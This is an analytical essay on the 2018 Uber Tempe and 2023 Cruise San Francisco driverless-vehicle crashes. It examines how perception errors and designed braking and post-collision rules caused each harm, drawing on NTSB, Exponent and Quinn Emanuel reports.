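# The Uber Tempe and Cruise San Francisco Crashes as Failures of Specified Driving Behavior

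## The two crashes and the bodies that investigated them

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was walking a bicycle across North Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the ADS detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. It also did not brake hard, because its design withheld emergency braking and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The operator, who was 44, was streaming a television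 show on her phone and was looking down until about a second before the vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph.

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her, and stopped. A split second later, it set off again to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. The speeds and distances come from a reconstruction by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

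Neither vehicle carried a passenger, but they were at different stages of development. Uber's was a test vehicle with a safety operator, the person who must watch the road and take over when the ADS fails. Cruise's was a robotaxi in commercial service. The company had run driverless rides in San Francisco since September 2021 and charged for them since June 2022. With nobody in the driver's seat, only remote assistance staff in Arizona could help. Such staff connect to a driverless vehicle to view its situation and advise or instruct it. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, according to Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Philip Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), but the vehicle was already pulling over.

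### From sensing to braking

An ADS runs through a chain of steps many times a second. One situation it might face is a man wheeling a trash bin off the curb forty yards ahead of the car.

The software first detects, classifies and tracks the objects around the vehicle, a step called perception. Uber's Volvo did this with eleven cameras, eight radars and one roof-mounted lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. To perceive a man with a bin, the software has to detect him, classify him as a pedestrian, which the bin makes harder, and track him from one moment to the next. Path prediction then estimates where he will go. It can use his object type and his tracking history, the stored earlier positions from which the software infers his motion. Next, motion planning compares his likely path with the car's and picks a speed and a course, which the brakes and steering carry out.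 An early mistake can affect every later step. If the software classifies the man as a parked object, it will predict that he stays where he is, which gives the planner no reason to slow the car.

Much of what happens in this chain depends on choices that engineers made long before the man left the curb, such as how hard the car may brake, how long it should wait in case the alarm is false, and what it should do after it has hit something. These choices make up its specified driving behavior, which is what the vehicle is designed to do in a given situation, including its thresholds, priorities and fallbacks. Some links in the chain are learned from data instead of written as rules. Cruise predicted paths with a deep learning model, whereas Uber's software gave most classes of object a typical goal (a vehicle in a travel lane would normally keep going along that lane). But at both companies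 people had decided in advance how the vehicle should respond to an emergency or a collision.

The man with the bin can come to harm in three quite different ways:

- **A broken component.** The lidar fails, and the car loses the measurements it needs to place him.
- **A wrong perception.** Every sensor works, but the software takes the man and his bin for a parked motorcycle.
- **A harmful designed response.** The software recognizes him and predicts his path correctly, then follows a rule that allows only gentle braking, because somebody was worried about rear-end collisions. The car does exactly what its designers told it to do, and it hits him.

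Both crashes involved a perception error and a design choice. In Tempe, the software misread the pedestrian, and the design also withheld braking that might have made the impact less severe. In San Francisco, the software misjudged where the woman had struck the car and therefore selected a response, pulling over, that was disastrous for a person under the wheels. It is hard to determine how much of the harm came from the error and how much from the design in each case.

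Broken components do not appear to have caused either crash. NTSB investigators examined the Volvo's braking, lighting, suspension and electrical systems and found no defect that could have affected its performance, and the ADS had logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. Exponent likewise found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash. Early on the day of that crash, the Cruise vehicle had requested recalibration of its right front camera, but technicians cleaned the sensor and ran calibration tests, which confirmed that they had fixed the problem. Both findings rest partly on the companies' own logs. Koopman disputes much of Cruise's account but accepts that no fault contributed to the crash, and he takes this as a reason to look harder at the design.

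A functional insufficiency is a hazard that arises because the intended function is inadequate for the situation, even though no component has failed. Koopman takes the concept from ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of a vehicle's intended functions. It covers both the misread trash bin and the rule about gentle braking, so it is useful for identifying such problems but less useful for distinguishing between them. It does guard against concluding that a design is sound because no fault was found.

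The minimal risk condition also matters for the San Francisco crash. SAE J3016, an engineering document that defines the vocabulary of driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped state that an ADS seeks when it cannot or should not continue the trip. As Koopman points out, nothing in the definition requires the risk to be the lowest available, and J3016 disclaims safety as part of its scope. A company therefore has to decide which stopped states are good enough. After certain collisions and faults, Cruise used a pullover maneuver, an automatic movement out of traffic. This is sensible for a car with minor damage in a busy lane, but a car that has just stopped on top of a person is already in a stable, stopped state, and the safest thing it can do is stay there.

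### What each body set out to find

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that Congress has charged with investigating transportation accidents, determining their probable cause and recommending improvements. It does not assign fault. Its regulations describe its investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department were parties to the Tempe investigation, and the NTSB relied on Uber for the vehicle's data. Its account is still about as good as public evidence gets on the technical questions, because its investigators worked through the sensor output themselves and published a timeline of what the software registered and did, down to tenths of a second.

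The NTSB's probable cause statement attributes the Tempe crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her. It lists three contributing factors at Uber, all of which the Board traced to an inadequate safety culture: weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works). It also lists the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. It does not mention the braking design, so someone who reads only the statement will think the software hardly mattered. But in its numbered findings, the Board concluded that the ban on emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads, and that Uber had not adequately managed its system's known limitations.

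The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of vehicles and their equipment, and handles defects and recalls. At the time of the Tempe crash, it offered only guidance and a voluntary safety self-assessment to companies testing an ADS. The NTSB urged it to make the self-assessment mandatory. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA a month after the San Francisco crash, describes a defect in the software that detects collisions and chooses the response, and estimates that all 950 copies of the company's driverless software had it.

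The recall is compatible with Exponent's finding of no software fault. Exponent was looking for a malfunction, while a recall concerns a defect that endangers people, and software can produce the wrong response without malfunctioning. Cruise wrote the recall report itself, so the report is good evidence of what the company meant its vehicles to do, but weaker evidence of whether that was wise.

States decide who may operate on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had allowed Cruise to run without a safety driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had allowed it to charge for rides. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Arizona had no safety-based process for reviewing and approving applications to test an ADS at the time of the Tempe crash, and the NTSB criticized the state for still not having one 20 months later.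 Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the bodies then investigating Cruise.

The fullest public accounts of the San Francisco crash, however, come from two firms that Cruise hired.

Exponent performed a technical root cause analysis. Its engineers inspected the vehicle, spent several days reviewing the recorded data frame by frame, interviewed Cruise staff and examined Cruise's own root cause analysis. They depended on Cruise for nearly all of this, and Exponent cautioned that it could not guarantee the accuracy or completeness of the information Cruise supplied. It also did not have time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the software, and it excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from its scope. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in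 *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants.

Cruise also blacked out whole paragraphs, figures and even acronyms in the analysis it released. Smith fairly complains that the redactions hide something as harmless as the number of cameras on the car. The redactions about the pullover maneuver are more serious. Exponent says it reviewed Cruise's documents on the design intent behind the maneuver and the justification for where the vehicle may pull over, but the text that follows is redacted. So are most of the details of how the software ranked collisions by severity and matched each one to a stopping response. An outsider would want to judge this specified driving behavior. The public can see what the vehicle did and roughly which rule it was following, but not Cruise's reasons for the rule.

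Cruise and GM jointly retained the law firm Quinn Emanuel the day after the DMV's suspension to find out what Cruise had told regulators and other officials about the crash. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It did not interview the regulators who said Cruise had withheld information from them, and some of the people it wanted to interview had left in Cruise's layoffs and declined or did not respond. Quinn Emanuel expressly left the safety of Cruise's vehicles and operations to people with engineering expertise. Its report also offers little about GM, Cruise's parent company. Smith notes that it quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's.

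Exponent investigated why the vehicle moved, and Quinn Emanuel investigated who told what to whom. Neither examined whether a driverless car should move by itself at all after hitting something that might be a person. Koopman does, without outside funding, but he had to build his analysis from the same two reports, so it has the same gaps. He acknowledges this and recommends assuming that both reports put Cruise in the most favorable light possible.

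In a report Cruise paid for, Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably also have hit the woman after the Nissan threw her into the lane. That finding favors Cruise, so it deserves close scrutiny. Exponent also concluded that, in the next few seconds, an alert and attentive driver would have known that there had been an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating. There is good reason to believe this second finding, since it goes against the client's interests.

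## What the Uber software was designed to do, and what it did

The operator engaged the ADS about 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, and the car drove itself until 0.02 seconds before impact. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. Uber let the ADS drive only on routes the company had mapped in advance, and the mapped route served as the car's starting plan. The software adjusted that plan whenever it predicted that an object's path would cross the car's.

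Much therefore depended on the prediction. The ADS detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away, but until 1.5 seconds before impact it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. When it detected an emergency, separate rules made it wait before braking and limited how hard it could brake afterwards.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The table below follows the timeline in the NTSB's crash report. An earlier version appears in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report on the software. The group that produced that report consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and a technical adviser from Volvo, so both companies had a chance to correct it.

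| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; clear of the car's path | Radar made the first detection and estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as are all later labels) | Static | The ADS treated her as a new object, with no history and no known velocity |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | The label changed, so there was no history |
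| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car | The label held, so the ADS used her history and a vehicle's usual goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between static and left through lane | The history became unavailable at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | The label changed, so there was no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | The label held |
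| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | The ADS planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering around her was no longer possible; the ADS recognized an emergency and began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Suppression ended; the ADS sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
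| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | The operator took the wheel, which disengaged the ADS |

The speeds near the bottom fall because the car was slowing for a right turn at Curry Road, the next intersection on its route. The ADS had planned that slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact. It did not plan to slow for the woman until the last fifth of a second, and because of a communication delay, it is unclear whether this second slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

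Some accounts use slightly different numbers because they rely on the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2018), published two months after the crash. The *Preliminary Report* put the first detection at about six seconds before impact, with the car at 43 mph, and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds before impact. It also gave the order of the labels as unknown object, vehicle, bicycle, which leaves out the radar's initial "vehicle". The later figures are better, though the differences don't change the story much.

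### How the software predicted her path

The ADS could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It combined data from lidar, radar and cameras, and prioritized certain tracking methods and more recent observations. The cameras may have contributed little that night, since the woman becomes visible in footage from the ADS's forward camera only about two seconds before impact.

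Once the software had labeled an object, it generated several possible trajectories for it, based on the typical goal of that kind of object and on the object's tracking history. Three rules mattered in the Tempe crash.

Under one rule, if the software reclassified an object, it no longer considered the object's earlier positions when it generated a new trajectory. If it had tracked something for seconds as a vehicle and then relabeled it a bicycle, it treated the object as a bicycle that had just appeared.

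Another rule applied to objects classified as "other." Because the software could not identify these objects, it assigned them no goal and treated their current locations as fixed. The ADS treated such an object as a possible obstacle only if its location was directly in the car's path.

Under the last rule, the ADS assigned no explicit goal, such as crossing the road, to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that she would cross, but only from her observed velocity, and only while it continually detected her and classified her as a pedestrian.

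The woman was walking steadily from the median, on the car's left, toward the right side of the road. At 5.6 seconds she was about ten feet from the median curb, and the radar estimated her speed. Less than half a second later, the lidar detected an unknown object. The ADS treated the object as new, so it had no history for calculating a velocity and predicted that she would stay where she was.

The ADS reclassified her as a "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, again discarding her tracking history and treating her as static. The label then held for a moment, and the ADS switched to its standard forecast for a vehicle, predicting that she would travel along the left through lane, which she had just entered. Neither forecast gave the software a reason to slow down, because the Volvo could have safely passed either a motionless object there or a car travelling along that lane.

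For about the next second, the label switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other". Each switch cleared the history and returned the forecast to static. When the label stayed the same, the ADS forecast travel along the lane. The same sequence started again when the label changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. By 1.5 seconds, the woman had walked across most of a lane 13.6 feet wide, and the ADS had not predicted at any point in the timeline that she was crossing it.

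The ADS then classified her as "other" again. She was now partly in the Volvo's lane, and the ADS planned to pass her on the right. That would have been reasonable for a fixed object, but she was walking to the right. As *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) points out, a plan that treated her as static could not avoid her once she moved closer. The plan stayed valid for two more data points, but by 1.2 seconds before impact she had walked into the space it needed.

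The prediction that set off the emergency was probably wrong as well. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the ADS classified her as a bicycle in the Volvo's lane. The ADS usually assumed that a bicycle in a travel lane would continue along it with traffic, so it had most likely predicted a cyclist traveling ahead of the car. It correctly identified an obstacle in the car's path, but it still had not predicted that she would cross.

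The NTSB attributes the failed prediction to the wrong labels, the loss of tracking history and the lack of a jaywalking goal. The lost history can't be the whole explanation, though most retellings concentrate on it. The timeline, which lists only changes, shows that the label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. For about a second, the software could use her recent positions, which would have shown her moving sideways, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to a second of evidence about where she was going.

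The timeline also doesn't quite fit the rules. As the NTSB describes them, a newly reclassified bicycle could immediately be assigned the goal of traveling along its lane. That seems to have happened at 1.2 seconds. At 2.6 seconds, however, the newly labeled bicycle was static at first and got a path along the lane only at the next entry. The NTSB cautions that path prediction was complex and depended on many factors that the table omits. The rules explain the pattern of the errors well, but they aren't enough to recalculate each forecast.

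*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis* uses the crash to raise a more general difficulty. An engineer who sees only that the predicted trajectory was wrong cannot tell whether the prediction software was at fault or had merely received a wrong label from perception. The paper suggests asking what would have happened if the classification had been right, and what would have happened if the prediction had been. In Tempe, the NTSB's account of the rules goes some way toward an answer even before anyone runs such a test. Perception produced labels that were wrong and kept changing. But Uber's engineers had also made the forecast depend heavily on the label, and had specified that each change would discard what the ADS had already measured. (Uber later changed the software to keep the history.)

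### Could the software recognize a pedestrian away from a crosswalk?

The NTSB gives two accounts of why the woman never got the label "pedestrian", and they are hard to reconcile.

In the factual part of its crash report, the NTSB wrote that the ADS failed to recognize her as a pedestrian or predict her path correctly because there was no crosswalk. It added that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Fortune (2019) quoted nearly the same words when the investigators' documents came out that November. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* went further and reported that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk.

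In the same report's analysis, the NTSB wrote that the ADS "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. It attributed the wrong labels to the difficulty any ADS has in identifying objects.

The analysis is more convincing, mainly because it agrees with the prediction rules. Those rules allowed the ADS to predict that a person away from a crosswalk would cross midblock, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. That rule would be pointless if the ADS could never classify anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. The conflicting sentence also appears to combine two separate failures. An earlier version of it, in the NTSB's factual report, says that the system neither classified her as a pedestrian nor predicted her goal "as a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist". The missing crosswalk explains why the software had no crossing goal to give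 her, but not why it classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle from the lidar data.

The difference between the two accounts affects how much of the failure counts as a design failure. If IEEE Spectrum's version were correct, Uber would have built software that could not recognize pedestrians on most of the road, and the label it gave her would have followed directly from that choice. According to the analysis, the label was a perception error that the design made much more harmful.

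On this second version, the rule about pedestrians away from crosswalks may never have applied to her, though the NTSB does not say this explicitly. The rule governed objects labeled "pedestrian", and she never had that label. The predictions that kept the car on course came from the rules for vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects. The missing crossing goal was a serious gap, and it would have mattered a great deal if the software had recognized her as a pedestrian even occasionally. But fixing that gap alone, without changing the classifier or the other rules, might not have changed anything that night.

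### The emergency rules

Uber's engineers wanted the car to drive smoothly, and most changes to its plan were gradual. They wrote separate rules for situations where gradual changes would not be enough, such as a pedestrian darting out from behind an obstruction.

The rules started from two limits on braking. The ADS was allowed to slow the car by at most 7 meters per second squared (0.71 g), or about 16 mph every second. Tempe police determined that the car could average 0.92 g on that stretch of road. The second limit, on jerk, capped how fast braking force could build up at 5 meters per second cubed. At that rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, which was longer than the ADS had left when it recognized the emergency.

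If avoiding a collision required more than either limit allowed, the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then began action suppression, a one-second period in which it withheld braking. During that second, the ADS was supposed to verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator was to take over. Uber said it had introduced the delay because it was concerned about false alarms.

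If the ADS could still avoid the collision within its limits after that second, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not use its maximum braking merely to make an impact less severe.

These rules worked poorly together because an emergency was by definition a situation that called for more braking than the ADS was allowed to use, and a second without braking brought the car closer to the hazard. The ADS would therefore rarely be able to stop in time after that second unless something else had changed, such as the pedestrian moving on or the alarm proving false.

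Suppose two people step in front of the car on separate occasions. Avoiding the first takes 6.9 m/s² of braking, with a build-up inside the jerk limit, so the situation is not an emergency and the ADS may brake at once. Avoiding the second takes 7.1 m/s², so the ADS withholds braking for a second, determines that a collision is now unavoidable within its limits, and begins to slow gently, braking far less than it would for the first person.

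The woman in Tempe was in the second position, and the software responded to the emergency as Uber had designed it to. When the ADS recognized the emergency, the car was traveling at 43.2 mph, and avoiding her would have required more braking than the limits allowed. One second later, the operator had not taken control, and the ADS still could not avoid the collision within its limits. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

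Uber relied mainly on the operator for protection in an emergency. The company expected her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake pedal, and to step in if a collision was truly imminent. She was looking down when suppression began, but the system would not have alerted even an attentive operator that it had begun. Suppression was partly meant to give the operator time to act on a possible collision, but the alert came only when it ended. That left her a fifth of a second, too little time for anyone to do much.

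According to both of the NTSB's later reports, the system was designed to alert the operator only after the one-second suppression period, and only if the ADS could not avoid the collision within its limits. The NTSB states that the operator received no alert when suppression started. Accounts of the crash often get this wrong. IEEE Spectrum reported that action suppression alerted the driver at the same time as it held back the brakes, which makes the design look considerably better than it was. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* errs the other way, stating that the system was not designed to alert the operator at all.

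### Volvo's own emergency braking

These rules were separate from City Safety, the XC90's factory-installed Volvo system, which included automatic emergency braking (AEB). City Safety could detect pedestrians and bicyclists, warn the driver, and then brake if she did not respond. At speeds up to 43 mph, it could prevent a collision with a pedestrian or reduce its severity by slowing the car by as much as 28 mph.

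City Safety was active whenever a person drove the car manually. It switched off automatically, along with Volvo's other driver assistance functions, when the operator engaged Uber's ADS. The air bags and seat belt pretensioners stayed on. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to set this up, so it happened on every automated trip. Because the assistance functions were off on the night of the crash, the Volvo module that normally records them had no data from them to store. Volvo later had to run simulations to find out how City Safety would have responded.

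Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for switching Volvo's system off. Uber's and Volvo's radars operated on the same frequencies, so one system was highly likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module could receive commands from both Volvo's AEB and Uber's ADS, but Volvo had not designed it to prioritize one over the other. Both reasons concern whether the two systems could run in the same car, whereas Uber's own emergency rules were based on concerns about false alarms and a smooth ride.

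The confusion between the two systems began with the *Preliminary Report*, although the NTSB described them separately there. In one paragraph, it wrote that the Volvo functions, including AEB, were disabled under computer control. In another, it reported Uber's statement that emergency braking maneuvers were "not enabled" under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The second passage was about Uber's software but didn't name it, so a reader who had just learned that Volvo's emergency braking was off could easily think both passages were about Volvo's system.

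On the day the NTSB released the document, Fortune (2018) reported that Uber disabled Volvo's AEB to reduce the potential for erratic behavior. A day later, Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) gave the same reason for disabling it.

The mistake persists in other forms. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a comparative legal study, says Uber disabled its own self-driving system's emergency braking to minimize clashes with human intervention. Its footnote cites the IEEE Spectrum article, but that article gives radar interference as the reason for switching off City Safety and false alarms as the reason for action suppression. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security in AI systems, says only that emergency braking was disabled, without specifying whose system it was.

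"Disabled" is accurate for Volvo's AEB, City Safety, which could not act at all, but misleading for Uber's ADS, which could brake at up to 0.71 g as long as that was enough to avoid a collision. To fix both, an engineer would have had to turn City Safety back on and separately remove the ADS's one-second suppression of braking.

The NTSB found that Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) without giving its own automated driving system (ADS) the same abilities. The AEB would brake to lessen an impact it could not prevent, but the ADS would not brake hard for that purpose. The NTSB concluded that the ADS was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the factory system it had replaced.

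## What the Cruise vehicle was designed to do after a collision, and why it moved

The rules that mattered most in the San Francisco crash governed the seconds after a collision, rather than the last second before it, as in Tempe. Cruise's software was designed to detect a collision, estimate how likely it was to have injured someone, and select a way of stopping based on that estimate. On October 2, 2023, the car hit a woman with its front bumper and ran over her, and the software selected a way of stopping that involved driving on.

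The fullest account of why the vehicle moved after the collision is the heavily redacted Exponent analysis that Cruise filed. Koopman collected its scattered figures into one timeline with page references, and added speeds that he read off the graphs. The table below combines the analysis and his timeline, and counts time from the moment the front bumper touched the woman.

| Seconds from impact | Car's speed (mph) | What happened |
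|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Slowing for a red light | Lidar detected the woman, and the ADS classified her as a pedestrian |
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She left the car's lane and entered the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stopped in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | About 17.6 | The ADS dropped its track of her |
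| −1.17 | 17.9 | She came off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She landed in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.41 | – | The ADS predicted a collision |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The ADS sent braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hit her, and the software registered a side impact |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stopped |
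| 1.83 | 0 | The car began to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | – | Traction control intervened |
| 5.8 | – | A mismatch between the wheels put the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stopped for good, about 20 feet farther on |

### Before the impact

One of the car's lidars detected her while she was still on the sidewalk, approaching Market Street. The ADS labeled her a pedestrian and at first tracked her reliably as she crossed Market Street, waited on the corner and set off across 5th Street. Uber's software in Tempe never classified the woman its car hit as a pedestrian.

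The pedestrian stepped off the curb against the signal, about two seconds after the light had turned green for the Cruise car. The car's automated driving system predicted 0.2 seconds later that she would cross its lane. According to Koopman, its learned prediction model also predicted that she would leave the lane before the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating. It sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane.

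The forecast was right, since she cleared the lane well before the car reached the crosswalk. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, still objects to the acceleration, arguing that California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The code is a little looser than that, telling drivers to use due care and to reduce speed "or take any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe. Whatever the law requires, he is right that accelerating left the car less time to deal with a surprise.

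Oncoming traffic blocked the woman's way, and she stopped in front of the Nissan approaching in the next lane. In the video that Exponent reviewed, she does not appear to look toward the Nissan and seems to be waving or signaling, possibly at the oncoming cars. The ADS was tracking both her and the Nissan, and by 4.8 seconds before impact its forecasts for the two were consistent with a collision.

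The ADS did not act on this, because it used the forecasts only to check whether the woman or the Nissan would get in the car's way, and neither was about to. When it planned the car's path, it did not account for a possible collision between the two, or for where she might end up after one. Exponent lists the failure to anticipate that she might come back into the lane as a contributing factor. The car did move slightly to the right within its lane 4.6 seconds before impact, possibly because of the woman in the next lane, but it reduced that shift 0.3 seconds later.

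When the Nissan hit her, the ADS estimated that she was moving at 2.6 mph, so she was apparently no longer standing still. Koopman suggests that she might have been heading back to the curb she had come from, which would have taken her across the car's lane again, but readers of the public text cannot check this because Cruise redacted her direction. Exponent reports that, at the moment the Nissan hit her, the ADS did not expect her to enter the car's path. If Koopman is right, that prediction was already wrong before the Nissan touched her.

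The Nissan's driver did not brake before hitting her. The Nissan carried her for about 1.7 seconds, first on the hood and then on the roof, while it swerved left across the centerline and back to the right. Within a second of the collision, the ADS lost its track of her. It detected her only intermittently after that, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise vehicle hit her.

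A person tumbling over the roof of a swerving car is very hard to track. Koopman accepts that the system couldn't do it, but he thinks the more serious problem is what the software did after it lost track of the pedestrian. Someone whom another car has just hit a few feet away is still close by, but the design had no way to account for that, so the planner planned the car's motion as if she were not there.

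She landed face down in the left part of the car's lane. The ADS registered an unknown object and "occupied space" ahead, and about half a second after she landed it sent commands to brake and to steer right. Because brakes take time to act, the car had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent calculates that the car could have narrowly avoided her if the ADS had commanded braking the moment she landed.

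### How the software chose a response

Cruise redacted the tables that match collisions to responses, but the rest of Exponent's text gives an outline of the procedure:

1. The software detected a collision when several streams of data, most of them redacted, together exceeded a threshold. The threshold itself varied with the data.
2. It sorted whatever the car had hit into one of two groups. The first was motor vehicles and other large objects. The second was vulnerable road users, meaning people outside vehicles, and small objects. Anything it could not identify went into the second group, and it treated everything in that group as a person.
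3. It estimated whether the impact was on the front, the rear, the left side or the right side.
4. From these and other variables, it assigned a severity level, based on how likely the collision was to have injured someone.
5. It chose a way to stop. For a more severe collision this was an emergency stop, after which the car stayed where it was. For a less severe one it could be an "outermost lane stop", which was the pullover maneuver the car performed that night.

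By the second step, the software was already treating whatever the car had hit as a person, as a precaution. Exponent states that an unclassified object and a correctly labeled pedestrian would have led to the same response. The response therefore depended on the third step, where a frontal impact would have produced an emergency stop but a side impact produced a pullover. So the design allowed a driverless car to start moving again after hitting something it was treating as a person, as long as it had registered the impact on its side. The redacted tables may contain exceptions, but none applied in this crash.

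Cruise's reasons for drawing the line there are also redacted, but one can guess at them. If a cyclist clips the car's rear door and stays upright, the car registers a side impact and moves to the edge of the road so it doesn't block the lane. If a man trips off the curb and falls in front of the bumper, the car registers a frontal impact and stays put, because moving could injure the man under it. The rule is sensible in both cases, provided the software identifies the type of impact correctly. In San Francisco, the car hit a person head-on but responded as though the impact had been to its side.

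A version of the same logic appears in notes that a Cruise employee took the next morning, while the company was preparing to brief NHTSA. Matthew Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, proposed to explain the movement as the response to a "minor collision, so design response is a permissible lane pullover". Quinn Emanuel's report attributes the word "minor" to Cruise's remote assistance staff. But their opinion can't have set the car moving, because it restarted 1.83 seconds after impact, before they had connected. The car must have responded to its own software's severity rating. Koopman writes that the car requested guidance but began the maneuver without waiting for an answer.

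### Why the software registered a side impact

The collision detection software used the positions of objects the ADS had been tracking immediately before the impact to infer which part of the car had made contact. If the tracking was wrong, the inferred location would be wrong too.

The tracking was very poor by then. The system relied on lidar to detect and track objects for this purpose, and the woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidars could hardly detect her. Koopman attributes this to the car's body blocking their view. They could detect only one leg, which was bent up and out toward the next lane. With so few consistent detections, the system's last tracked position wrongly placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact.

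Exponent's analysis distinguishes the software's repeated loss of the label "pedestrian" from its error about where the woman was. Losing the label made no difference to what the car did after the collision, because Cruise had programmed the software to assume that an unidentified object might be a person. Koopman counts this precaution among the things that went right. Exponent describes no comparable precaution for location, and the software apparently accepted its estimate of the woman's position even though the estimate was based only on a leg. The redacted text might describe a cautious default for location, though it is hard to see how one could have been in force that night.

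Accounts differ on where the woman's body was at the moment of impact. Exponent describes her as face down on the road, and Cruise's recall likewise refers to a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Koopman maintains she was at least partly on the hood of the Cruise car before it ran over her. If so, the front of the car was carrying her in plain view, and the error about location is harder to excuse.

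His evidence is a remark by one of the remote assistance operators, who told a Cruise interviewer about a week later that the pedestrian had been "flung onto hood of AV". Quinn Emanuel learned of the interview only from the notes and could not question the operator. The pedestrian had been on the hood of the other car three seconds earlier, so the operator may have confused the two cars. Exponent's frame-by-frame review is probably more reliable, but the redactions cover this part of the crash.

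### The lane the car was already in

A side impact did not necessarily require the car to move. An outermost lane stop requires the car to be in the outermost lane, and it had already stopped there, in the right-hand lane of the two going its way. The Nissan was on its left, and a bike lane was on its right behind a row of flexible posts.

The ADS did not recognize this because its semantic map, a stored map that labels features such as lanes and their edges, mislabeled the outer edge of the lane. The software therefore rejected the car's current position as a place to stop and searched for another. Exponent doesn't explain what the wrong label was or how it got there.

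Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarizes the analysis as three mistakes about where the woman was, which part of the car hit her, and where the car itself was. The summary is fair, but the article calls these mistakes "technical failures", which a reader could easily take to mean that something had broken. As far as Exponent could tell, nothing had broken. The software followed its procedure using two false inputs, her position and the edge of the lane.

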